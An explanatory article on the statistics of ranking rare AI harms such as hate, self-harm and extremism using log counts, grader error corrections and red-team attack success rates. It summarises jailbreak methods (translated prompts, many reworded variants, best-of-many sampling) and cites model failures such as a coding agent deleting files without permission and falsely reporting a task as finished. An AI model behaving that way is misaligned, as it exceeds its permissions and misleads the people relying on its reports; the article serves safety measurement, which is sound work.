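# How to rank rare AI harms when almost none of them appear in the logs

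## What does it mean to rank harms that are almost never seen?

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT keep lists of the ways those systems can do harm. These include misuse, such as a user getting help with a violent crime, and model failures, such as a reply that falsely reports a task as finished. A safety team has to divide limited time among dozens of these harms, so it helps to know which happen most often. Teams usually find out by counting cases in a random sample of conversation logs, which works for common harms. But many serious harms appear in only a few of every 100,000 replies, so a sample of several thousand replies will usually contain no cases of a given one. If twenty types of harm all have a count of zero, the team can't use the counts to rank them.

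Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Rosen (2019) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* how Facebook sampled views of posts to estimate how often people saw content that broke its rules. In four of the most severe policy areas (child nudity and sexual exploitation, illicit gun and drug sales, suicide and self-injury, terrorist propaganda), the samples often held too few violations for an estimate, and sometimes held none. Facebook instead published an upper limit of 4 views in every 10,000, or 0.04%. The limit was the same for all four areas, so it didn't show which was the most common. Frequent violations are much easier to rank. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% and adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08%, and these ranges don't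 overlap.

### Rates, signals and graders

A *harm category* is one defined type of misuse or model failure, such as unsafe help with self-harm. Its *incidence rate* is how often it occurs per unit of use, usually per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies from the model). The denominator of the rate is the *exposure*, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. A *direct count* is the number of cases found in a sample of real logs. For example, three cases in 50,000 turns give an estimated rate of 6 per 100,000.

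An *indirect signal* is any other evidence about a category's rate, such as findings from red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weak points, or results from difficult test prompts, user complaints, or old conversations replayed with a new model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of replay, called deployment simulation, among current methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

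Most indirect signals are not incidence rates, even when they are reported as percentages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports results on conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model could fail on 10% of the test prompts in a category and still almost never fail there in real use, because users rarely make such requests. The test scores might still help rank the categories, but one has to check whether they do.

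Developers who count harms directly can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they use a *grader*, a model or classifier that decides whether a response belongs to a harm category. When the harm is rare, even small flaws in the grader can greatly distort the count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

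Suppose, hypothetically, that 4 of every 100,000 turns contain some harm. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000 will report about 13.6 cases per 100,000, of which 3.6 are real and 10 are false alarms. If false alarms are more common in some categories than in others, the measured ranking will partly reflect the graders' mistakes. Human experts can't settle every case either. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

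### Four different orders

Someone who asks which harm is the most common could have several orders in mind, and these can disagree.

Ranking harms by rate per turn shows how likely an average reply is to contain each one. Ranking them by total cases also takes into account the number of turns in which each could occur. The two rankings are identical if every category draws on the same traffic, but they can differ when harms arise in different products. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 50 of every 100,000 turns, and a chat assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 5 of every 100,000. If the agent handles 1 million turns a month and the assistant handles 100 million, the agent deletes files without permission 500 times a month and the assistant gives dangerous advice 5,000 times.

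A rate among people at risk counts only turns from users whom the harm could reach. Suppose unsafe help with self-harm occurs in 4 of every 100,000 turns, and only 100 of those 100,000 turns come from people in crisis. If all four failures are among those 100 turns, the rate for people in crisis is 4%, or 4,000 per 100,000. Hateful language could reach almost anyone, so its rate barely changes when only people at risk are counted. If it occurs in 40 of every 100,000 turns, it is ten times as common as unsafe self-harm help across all turns, but only about one-hundredth as common among people at risk.

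Real rankings can also change with the unit of exposure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. But suicide ranked higher by share of messages, at 0.05% against 0.03%. Part of that gap may come from the definitions, since the message figure for suicide also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. These figures are closer to measures of exposure than of harm, because they count what users expressed and not how often the model replied badly.

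Finally, harms can be ranked by expected harm, which is the rate multiplied by a severity weight. In an invented example, insults aimed at the user occur 60 times per 100,000 turns and have a severity of 1, while dangerous advice on drug doses occurs twice per 100,000 turns and has a severity of 100. Insults are 30 times as frequent, but dosing advice ranks first by expected harm, with a score of 2 × 100 = 200 against 60 × 1 = 60. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the severities is larger than the ratio of the rates, which is 30 here. If dosing advice had a severity of 20, insults would stay ahead by 60 to 40.

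Severity weights are judgements, and two sensible teams could easily choose 20 and 100 for the same harm. The rate of a harm is a fact about how people use the system and how it responds, though it is hard to measure. That is a good reason to rank harms by frequency before weighting them by severity. Weighting still requires decent rates, since a tenfold error in a rate produces a tenfold error in expected harm.

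### Nine rates that are known

For most rare harms, there is no public figure to check a ranking against. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful exception. The team at OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from early 2026, misbehaved in real ChatGPT traffic across 20 categories. The table shows the nine categories for which OpenAI also had scores on a set of difficult test prompts. The last column, calculated from the rates, gives the expected number of cases in a sample of 10,000 turns.

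| Harm category | What it covers | Rate per 100,000 turns | Expected cases in 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual material that the rules forbid | 110.2 | 11.0 |
| Harassment | Abuse or threats that fall outside the hate category | 63.4 | 6.3 |
| Hate | Abuse of protected groups | 39.0 | 3.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Help with violent harm or related crime | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Violence | Forbidden depictions of gore or injury | 13.7 | 1.4 |
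| Sexual content involving minors | Forbidden sexual material about minors | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Help with illegal acts that involve no direct violence | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda or help for extremist causes | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Self-harm | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 0.4 |

A team with 10,000 graded turns could probably tell that sexual content is more common than extremism, but it would be very unlikely to rank the lower six rows correctly.

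The rates come from about 700,000 de-identified conversations, held between 12 and 26 March 2026, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, employees' traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies' software calls the model), the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. People who plan to misuse a model might well prefer some of those channels, so the harms could rank differently across all of OpenAI's traffic.

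The figures also depend on the graders that produced them. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the final assistant turn, using a separate grader for each category. A harm that builds up over a long conversation therefore counts only if the grader detects it in that last reply. Williams and colleagues validated the graders but accept that they may be imperfect, so the figures are "known" only to within the errors of this one grading procedure.

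Even with a sample this large, the order of some neighbouring harms is uncertain. If the graders labelled one turn in each of the 700,000 conversations, the rates correspond to roughly 32 cases of extremism and 26 of self-harm, a gap that chance alone could produce. The ranking also applies to only one model at one time. For the earlier GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found the bottom two in the opposite order, with self-harm at 5.0 per 100,000 and extremism at 0.8.

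Such rates are valuable because researchers can use them to test an indirect signal. They can withhold the rates, rank the nine categories using the signal alone, and compare that ranking with the measured one. If the two are close, there is some reason to trust the signal for categories with no count to check against, but only some, because the categories with known rates are necessarily the less rare ones. Even self-harm, the rarest of the nine, occurs about once in 27,000 turns. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. A signal that ranks the nine categories correctly could still be useless for harms that rare.

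### Measuring how well two orders agree

The standard measure of agreement between two orderings is Spearman's *rank correlation*. It equals 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and it is around 0 when they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Take four of the categories above and an invented signal that orders them slightly wrongly:

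| Harm category | Rank by measured rate | Rank by signal | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harassment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6. If the signal had swapped only sexual content and harassment, ρ would be 0.8. If it had swapped only sexual content and self-harm, the top and bottom harms, ρ would fall to −0.8, because squaring gives large displacements much more weight.

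Scores on short lists need caution. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so random guessing gets a perfect score about 4% of the time, while nine items have 362,880 possible orders. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps between rates. Swapping violence with sexual content involving minors (13.7 and 12.3) counts the same as swapping sexual content with harassment (110.2 and 63.4), though the second mistake would mislead a safety team far more.

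The choice of what to rank also matters. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could stand in for OpenAI's private logs. Within each of 18 categories, they ranked OpenAI models by their real rates of misbehaviour and again by their rates on WildChat. The rank correlation averaged 0.57. Separately, they ranked 11 models from several companies by overall misbehaviour on WildChat. That ranking had a correlation of 0.973 with the one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios.

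Both results are about ranking models. Ranking harm categories within one model is probably harder, because the prompts, the grader's strictness and the number of people who make such requests can all differ between categories. Comparing two models on the same category uses the same prompts and grader, so many errors affect both models alike.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they have to estimate a poverty rate for every district from a national survey that reached only a handful of people in most of them. They use small-area estimation, which adds other data about the districts, such as tax records. Epidemiologists also face this problem when they compare rates of a rare disease across counties, or of a rare side effect across drugs, and most of the counts are zero or one.

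## How much can a count of zero or one tell us?

A count of zero still sets an upper limit on how common a harm can be, but that limit depends only on the sample size. Finding a single case adds less information than one might expect.

### The rule of three

Say a harm occurs at a rate of $r$ per turn, and the turns are independent. Each turn is free of the harm with probability $1-r$, so the chance that all $N$ turns in a sample are free of it is

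$$(1-r)^N \approx e^{-Nr}$$

The approximation is very close when $r$ is small. The expected number of cases is $Nr$. A team that expects one case has a 37% chance of finding none, and a team that expects three has a 5% chance.

To get an upper limit, set $e^{-Nr}$ equal to 0.05 and solve for $r$. The answer is $r = \ln(20)/N$, or almost exactly $3/N$. Any higher rate would produce at least one case in more than 95% of samples, so a team that finds none can use $3/N$ as its 95% upper limit. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

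With no cases in 10,000 turns, the upper limit is 30 per 100,000. Six of the nine ChatGPT harm categories with known rates are rarer than that. With no cases in 1,000 turns, the limit is 300 per 100,000, which is higher than all nine rates. These limits are also a little too low for chat logs, because one persistent user can produce many cases, so turns are not fully independent. Sampling one turn per conversation helps, but several conversations may still come from the same person.

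The rule of three assumes that somebody would notice a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed, more cautiously, that their audit would find any new, unlisted type of misbehaviour with at least ten cases. Allowing for up to ten new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, they calculated that the audit was almost sure to find a type that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 expected cases in 700,000. For the same sample, the rule of three gives a threshold of about 0.4 per 100,000.

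An upper limit is a poor basis for a ranking. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, a thirtyfold spread that came entirely from differences in the number of patients. They warned surgeons that a higher limit from a smaller series doesn't mean a higher risk.

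Another mistake is to compare one harm's upper limit with another's observed rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three has no equally simple version for counts above zero, so people who compare risks may switch methods partway down the list. A team with 10,000 turns would rank a harm with no cases above a harm with two if it entered the first at its upper limit, 30 per 100,000, and the second at its observed rate, 20 per 100,000.

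### The nine harms in smaller samples

For each of the nine harms, the table shows how often a sample would contain no cases if the harm's measured rate is correct.

| Harm category | Rate per 100,000 | No cases in 1,000 turns | No cases in 10,000 turns | No cases in 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 33% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 53% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
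| Hate | 39.0 | 68% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 85% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 87% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 88% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 89% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 96% | 63% | 1% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 96% | 69% | 2% |

A sample of 1,000 turns contains about 2.7 cases on average across all nine categories, and around seven of the nine will be tied at zero. With 10,000 turns, two or three categories will typically be at zero, and most of the others in the lower half will have one or two cases each.

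One case in 10,000 turns is consistent with any rate from about 0.25 to 56 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. Seven of the nine categories have rates in that range. One case is also weak evidence of which harm is more common. If one harm is three times as common as another and the sample contains only one case of the two combined, there is a 75% chance that the case belongs to the more common harm. For extremism and self-harm, whose rates are closer, the chance is only 55%.

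The next table shows how the counts of two harms would compare at different sample sizes. The harms have rates of 12 and 4 per 100,000, close to those of sexual content involving minors and of self-harm.

| Turns in sample | Expected cases | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 and 0.04 | 10.9% | 85.6% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 56.6% | 31.1% | 12.3% |
| 50,000 | 6 and 2 | 89.8% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
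| 75,000 | 9 and 3 | 94.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Increasing the sample from 1,000 turns to 10,000 makes a wrong order more likely, because it breaks many of the ties, some of them in the wrong direction. Getting the right order from the counts 95% of the time takes about 75,000 turns.

Even then, the team wouldn't know that its sample was one of the good ones. For an 80% chance that the difference will also be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it needs roughly 200,000 turns. Extremism and self-harm are so close together that meeting the same standard would take about 8 million turns.

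### Adding half a case

Zeros cause trouble in calculations, because nobody can divide by a rate of zero or take its logarithm. The usual fix is to add a small amount to every count. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from $K$ cases in $N$ turns as

$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

This is the average of the rates that remain plausible after seeing the data, if we start from the Jeffreys prior. A prior describes which rates seemed plausible beforehand, and this one has the same effect as adding half a case and half a harmless turn to the data.

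Smoothing doesn't help rank harms with equal exposure. If five categories each have no cases in the same 10,000 turns, all five get a rate of 5 per 100,000 and remain tied.

When exposures differ, smoothed rates don't give a meaningful ranking. Suppose a team has graded 1,000 turns from a coding agent for unauthorised deletions and 100,000 chat turns for dangerous medical advice, and has found neither. The smoothed rates are 50 and 0.5 per 100,000. The rate for deletions is a hundred times higher only because the team has graded a hundredth as many turns. Deletions would even rank above a harm with four cases in 10,000 turns, which has a smoothed rate of 45 per 100,000.

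The choice of prior also matters more than usual when the count is zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, used an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. Doctors have used a new agent on 167 patients without any such reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues showed that priors meant to carry no information gave 95% limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

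They preferred a prior based on the old agent's record, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate for the new agent dropped to 0.022%, making it look much safer than the old one. It's doubtful that the data justify this, because an agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. Most of the drop comes from the shape of the prior, which puts much of its weight on risks extremely close to zero.

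Winkler and colleagues are right that outside information is the only way to learn more from a zero. But if a team ranks harms that each appeared zero times in equal-sized samples, the ranking comes from the outside information, and the team needs separate evidence that this information is reliable.

### False alarms outnumber real cases

So far the counts have been correct, but in practice they include a grader's false alarms.

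A medical case shows how much even very rare false alarms can matter. In *The First Positive* (2000), Smith, Winkler and Fryback describe how Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. The test had been negative for all 13,000 babies before her. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it gave one for every 13,000 healthy babies, the chance that she had the disorder was 4.9%. At the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance was 1.7%. Casey turned out to be healthy.

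A grader's measured rate mixes real cases with false alarms in the same way. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless turns that it flags. The measured rate $p$ is

$$p = s\,r + f(1-r)$$

When $r$ is tiny, $1-r$ is almost 1, so the measured rate includes nearly all of $f$. A false-positive rate of 0.01% adds about 10 cases per 100,000 turns, more than twice self-harm's rate of 3.7.

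When violations are rare, missed cases distort the total less than false positives do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* for Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts every day. If violations make up 0.1% of views, a false-positive rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured figure, while missing 10% of violations lowers it by only 10%. Pinterest's team therefore writes its grading prompts mainly to keep false positives down.

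OpenAI's self-harm grader flagged about 3.7 turns per 100,000, including any false alarms, so its false-positive rate must be below 1 in 10,000. But even 1 false alarm per 100,000 turns would account for over a quarter of those flags and exceed the difference between the self-harm and extremism rates, which is 0.9 per 100,000.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a team knows $s$ and $f$, it can solve the equation above for the real rate:

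$$\hat r = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. It subtracts the expected false alarms, then scales up the remainder to account for missed cases. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, it fails if $s$ equals $f$, because the test then flags real and harmless cases equally often and its results carry no information.

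*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for scores from model graders. A team has people label a calibration set, estimates $s$ and $f$ from it, and reports a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

Correcting a measured rate for the classifier's errors works well for common problems and often changes the rate little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on "skills" for AI agents, measured a vulnerability rate of 26.1% and corrected it to 26.5%. The classifier wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe skills and missed 17.5% of vulnerable ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. For a harm that almost never occurs, a grader with the same false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 5,800 of every 100,000 turns.

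With rare harms the correction often gives impossible answers. Suppose a self-harm grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the real rate is 3.7 per 100,000, and the team grades 10,000 turns. It should expect 1.3 flags, and the corrected rate depends on how many it gets:

| Flags in 10,000 turns | Chance of this result | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | −11.1 |
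| 1 | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 11.1 |
| 3 or more | 15% | 22.2 or more |

None of these is close to 3.7. Over many samples the estimates would average to the right answer, but the team has only one sample. Statisticians usually replace a negative estimate with zero, and Lee and colleagues also cut off their intervals at zero. In this example, that would give a corrected rate of zero more than 60% of the time, so the team would again have a list of ties.

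The table also assumes that the team knows the false-positive rate exactly. If people have checked 10,000 harmless turns and found one false alarm, the real rate could be anything from about 0.25 to 56 per 100,000. Grading more logs doesn't narrow that range. Lee and colleagues show that with unlimited test data, the interval's width depends entirely on the calibration set. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled responses are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within an interval of 10 percentage points. That is useful for accuracy but too wide for rare harms, because 10 percentage points is 10,000 cases per 100,000 turns.

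Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a harm measured at 3.7 per 100,000, that threshold is 0.37 per 100,000. Validating the grader then raises the same zero-count problem, because by the rule of three a team would have to check about 800,000 harmless turns and find no false alarms before it could say that the grader's false-positive rate was below the threshold.

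### Unequal false-positive rates change the order

If every grader had the same sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, none of this would affect the ranking much. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI models for drug discovery, gives the algebra for comparing two groups. When we subtract one group's measured rate from the other's, the false alarms cancel out, leaving $(s-f)$ times the real difference. This smaller difference is harder to detect in a small sample, but the same group still has the higher rate.

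Graders for different harms are unlikely to be so alike. Suppose non-violent wrongdoing has a real rate of 11.4 per 100,000 and self-harm has a real rate of 3.7, and both graders catch 90% of real cases. The wrongdoing grader wrongly flags 5 of every 100,000 harmless turns, and the self-harm grader wrongly flags 20. The measured rates are then 15.3 for wrongdoing and 23.3 for self-harm, so the ranking is backwards. A bigger sample would make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. With these real rates, the order flips when the self-harm grader's false-positive rate is more than about 7 per 100,000 higher than the wrongdoing grader's.

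Gaps like that are likely because some harms have far more borderline traffic than others, and borderline material tends to produce false positives. When experts at Pinterest reviewed false positives, they usually found borderline material rather than posts that were obviously fine. Many people discuss suicide with a chatbot for legitimate reasons, and a self-harm grader could wrongly flag any of those conversations.

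A team needs separate error rates for each harm, estimated on turns like the ones in its logs, even though calibrating one grader and reusing its error rates for the rest would save money. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a similar shortcut, using one set of error rates for two models. On biology questions, one grader's value of $s-f$ was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. With shared error rates, one corrected comparison in the study confidently ranked the worse model higher. Fiedler also found, in simulations, that a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. These tests compared models rather than harms, but the same formula applies to both.

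Missed cases can also reverse a ranking, though this takes a bigger difference between the graders. Wrongdoing is about three times as common as self-harm in this example, so even without false alarms, the order would flip if the self-harm grader caught 90% of cases and the wrongdoing grader caught less than 29%. Some graders are that weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, puts one grader's sensitivity at about 20%, although that figure is for patterns of failure, not single turns.

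A count of zero also rules out less when the grader misses many harms. If the grader is known to catch 20% of them, the upper limit after no flags in 10,000 turns rises from 30 per 100,000 turns to 150. If nobody has measured the share it catches, the count sets no upper limit, because a grader that never flags anything will produce a count of zero whatever the real rate is.

The easiest way to deal with false alarms is to have people read the flagged turns. If nine graders each had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they would flag about 34 turns in a sample of 10,000, which one person could review in an afternoon. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, uses a related method, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction only to reports that an earlier filter had picked out, where cases were about a thousand times as common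 as in the full set. According to the paper, a rate near 1 in 1,000 across all the reports would make the corrected count meaningless unless the classifier was almost perfect.

Reading the flagged turns doesn't reveal the cases that the graders missed. To estimate how many they missed, a team has to read turns that no grader flagged, where real cases are even rarer than in the logs as a whole.

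## Do red-team results show which harms are most frequent?

A red team can make a model fail hundreds of times in a week, so its results rarely contain the zeros that make log counts hard to use. Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts to make the model fail that succeed, according to a grader. This rate doesn't show which harms are most frequent, because it doesn't measure how many people try to cause each one.

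### Attempts times successes

A harm's incidence rate per turn is

$$r = a\,q + u$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per turn, $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $u$ is the rate of failures that nobody sought. A red team estimates only $q$. In this invented example, the harm with the higher attack success rate is much the rarer of the two:

| Harm category | Attempts per 100,000 turns | Attack success rate | Unsought failures per 100,000 | Incidence rate per 100,000 |
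|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | 2 | 40% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 400 | 5% | 1 | 21 |

Attacks on weapons instructions succeed eight times as often, but harassment is 26 times as common because users attempt it 200 times as often.

For some harms, $u$ makes up nearly the whole rate. Hardly anyone asks a coding agent to delete files without permission or to falsely report that it has finished a task. A red team can stage situations that provoke these failures, but multiplying the result by the number of deliberate attempts would give nearly zero.

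When harmful outputs that users didn't seek are negligible, a harm's incidence rate depends on how often users attempt it and how often they succeed, and the ranking mostly follows whichever of these varies more between categories. Suppose attempts typically vary by a factor of ten either side of the average, success rates vary by a factor of about three, and the two are unrelated. On a base-10 log scale, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the correlation between a harm's success rate and its incidence rate is $0.5/\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}$, or about 0.45. The correlation would be lower if developers trained their models hardest against the harms that users attempt most.

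Real data hint that the harms red-teamers elicit most easily may not be the most frequent. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested seven open models on translated and reworded versions of 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Of the six categories, harassment and bullying had the lowest attack success rate on every model. But in OpenAI's traffic, harassment was the second most common of the nine harms with known rates. This is far from a proper test because the models and definitions differ, but it is what we would expect if many more people attempt harassment than, say, chemical weapons.

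### Counting attempts in the logs

The formula becomes useful once a team also counts attempts, which are far more common than harms and appear in the logs even when the model refuses.

Suppose users seek a certain kind of unsafe help in 100 of every 100,000 turns and get it 4% of the time, so the harm occurs 4 times per 100,000 turns. A sample of 10,000 turns will contain, on average, 10 attempts and 0.4 harms. If a red team makes 200 attempts and 8 succeed, multiplying the attempt rate in the sample by the red team's success rate gives an estimate of the harm rate with a standard error of about 47% of the true rate. That is imprecise, but counting harms directly would require roughly 114,000 turns to be as precise.

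False alarms also distort a count of attempts less than a count of harms. In this example, ten false alarms per 100,000 turns would equal a tenth of the 100 attempts but two and a half times the 4 harms. But attempts can be harder to recognise than harmful replies, particularly in categories with a lot of borderline traffic, such as self-harm.

The product can even help when every attempt fails. Suppose a team finds 20 attempts in 100,000 turns and the model refused all of them. By the rule of three, the harm's rate is below 3 per 100,000. If red-teamers then make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the chance of success is below 1%, and the rate of harm from deliberate attempts is below about 0.2 per 100,000, or 0.3 if the team allows for chance in its count of attempts. (A product with billions of turns could still produce many cases at that rate, and pinning down the chance of success more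 closely takes sampling methods designed for tiny probabilities.)

All of this assumes that red-team attacks succeed about as often as users' own attempts. If the attacks succeed more often, the product is too high but still works as an upper limit, and if they succeed less often, it is too low to be one.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that models can comply more or less often with harmful requests when the requests are translated from English. Olmo 3.1 32B refused all 200 HarmBench requests in the original English but complied with 13.7% of the translated prompts. A red team that worked only in English would have badly underestimated the risk from people writing in other languages. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% of the prompts in English and 5.3% in translation, so no single correction for language would work for both models.

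Counting many tries as one attempt overstates how often a single try succeeds. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, about 0.4% of the translated prompts succeeded. But each request had around 870 variants, and for 74.5% of the requests at least one variant worked. A team that multiplied 74.5% by the number of attempts in its logs would overstate how often the harm occurs by a factor of nearly 200.

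If red-team attacks were stronger than users' attempts by the same factor in every category, the order of the products would still be right, but the factor probably differs between categories. People who ask for help with self-harm are often in distress and probably don't plan an attack on the model, while some people who want help with cybercrime will be experienced at getting around safeguards.

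### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teams don't always measure the same thing in each category either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions: *conceptual coherence* (the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing) and *measurement validity* (each rate measures the quantity it is supposed to). They wrote mainly about comparing models or attack methods, but both conditions apply to harm categories too.

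Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. The older method got a single response per request. If one response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one that is, so the two percentages measure different things.

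The same problem arises between harm categories if red-teamers try each request more times in some categories than in others, which is likely when they give more time to the most serious harms. Suppose a single try succeeds 1% of the time for weapons instructions and 5% of the time for fraud. If the team tries each weapons request 50 times and each fraud request 5 times, and counts a request as a success when any try works, it will report success rates of 39% for weapons and 23% for fraud.

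A red-team test can be invalid because of its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study with ten "harmful" prompts for each of 16 categories. Even without an attack, success rates reached 80–94% in categories such as adult content. One of the adult prompts was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a helpful answer wouldn't violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies. Political activities had the highest success rate under attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%. But Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A safety team that used this test to rank harms would have put political activities first largely because the prompts were mild.

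Grader errors can also undermine validity. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each system's responses. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that two rates are comparable, since the balance between missed successes and false alarms also affects them.

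### Graders that disagree about success

Some red-team graders make far more mistakes than that. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems, describes a red-team tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request. Graders that look for such text patterns catch roughly 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attempts really succeed, about six of every seven reported successes are false.

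False alarms also shrink the measured differences between categories, as they do with log counts. This kind of grader gives a measured success rate of 33% when the real rate is 5%, and 36% when the real rate is 10%, so a slightly higher false-alarm rate in the safer category would reverse the order.

Better graders still disagree, partly because they use different definitions of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took one from earlier work or let the grader decide what counted as harmful.

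Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders from this literature on the same 1,040 responses. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had each answered 520 harmful requests under the same attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. The first author also labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

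Six of the eight graders also put the two models within one percentage point of each other, but the other two differed on which model was weaker. Llama 2 looked weaker under HarmBench's own classifier (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while Llama 3 looked weaker under OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). Only OpenAI's result was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

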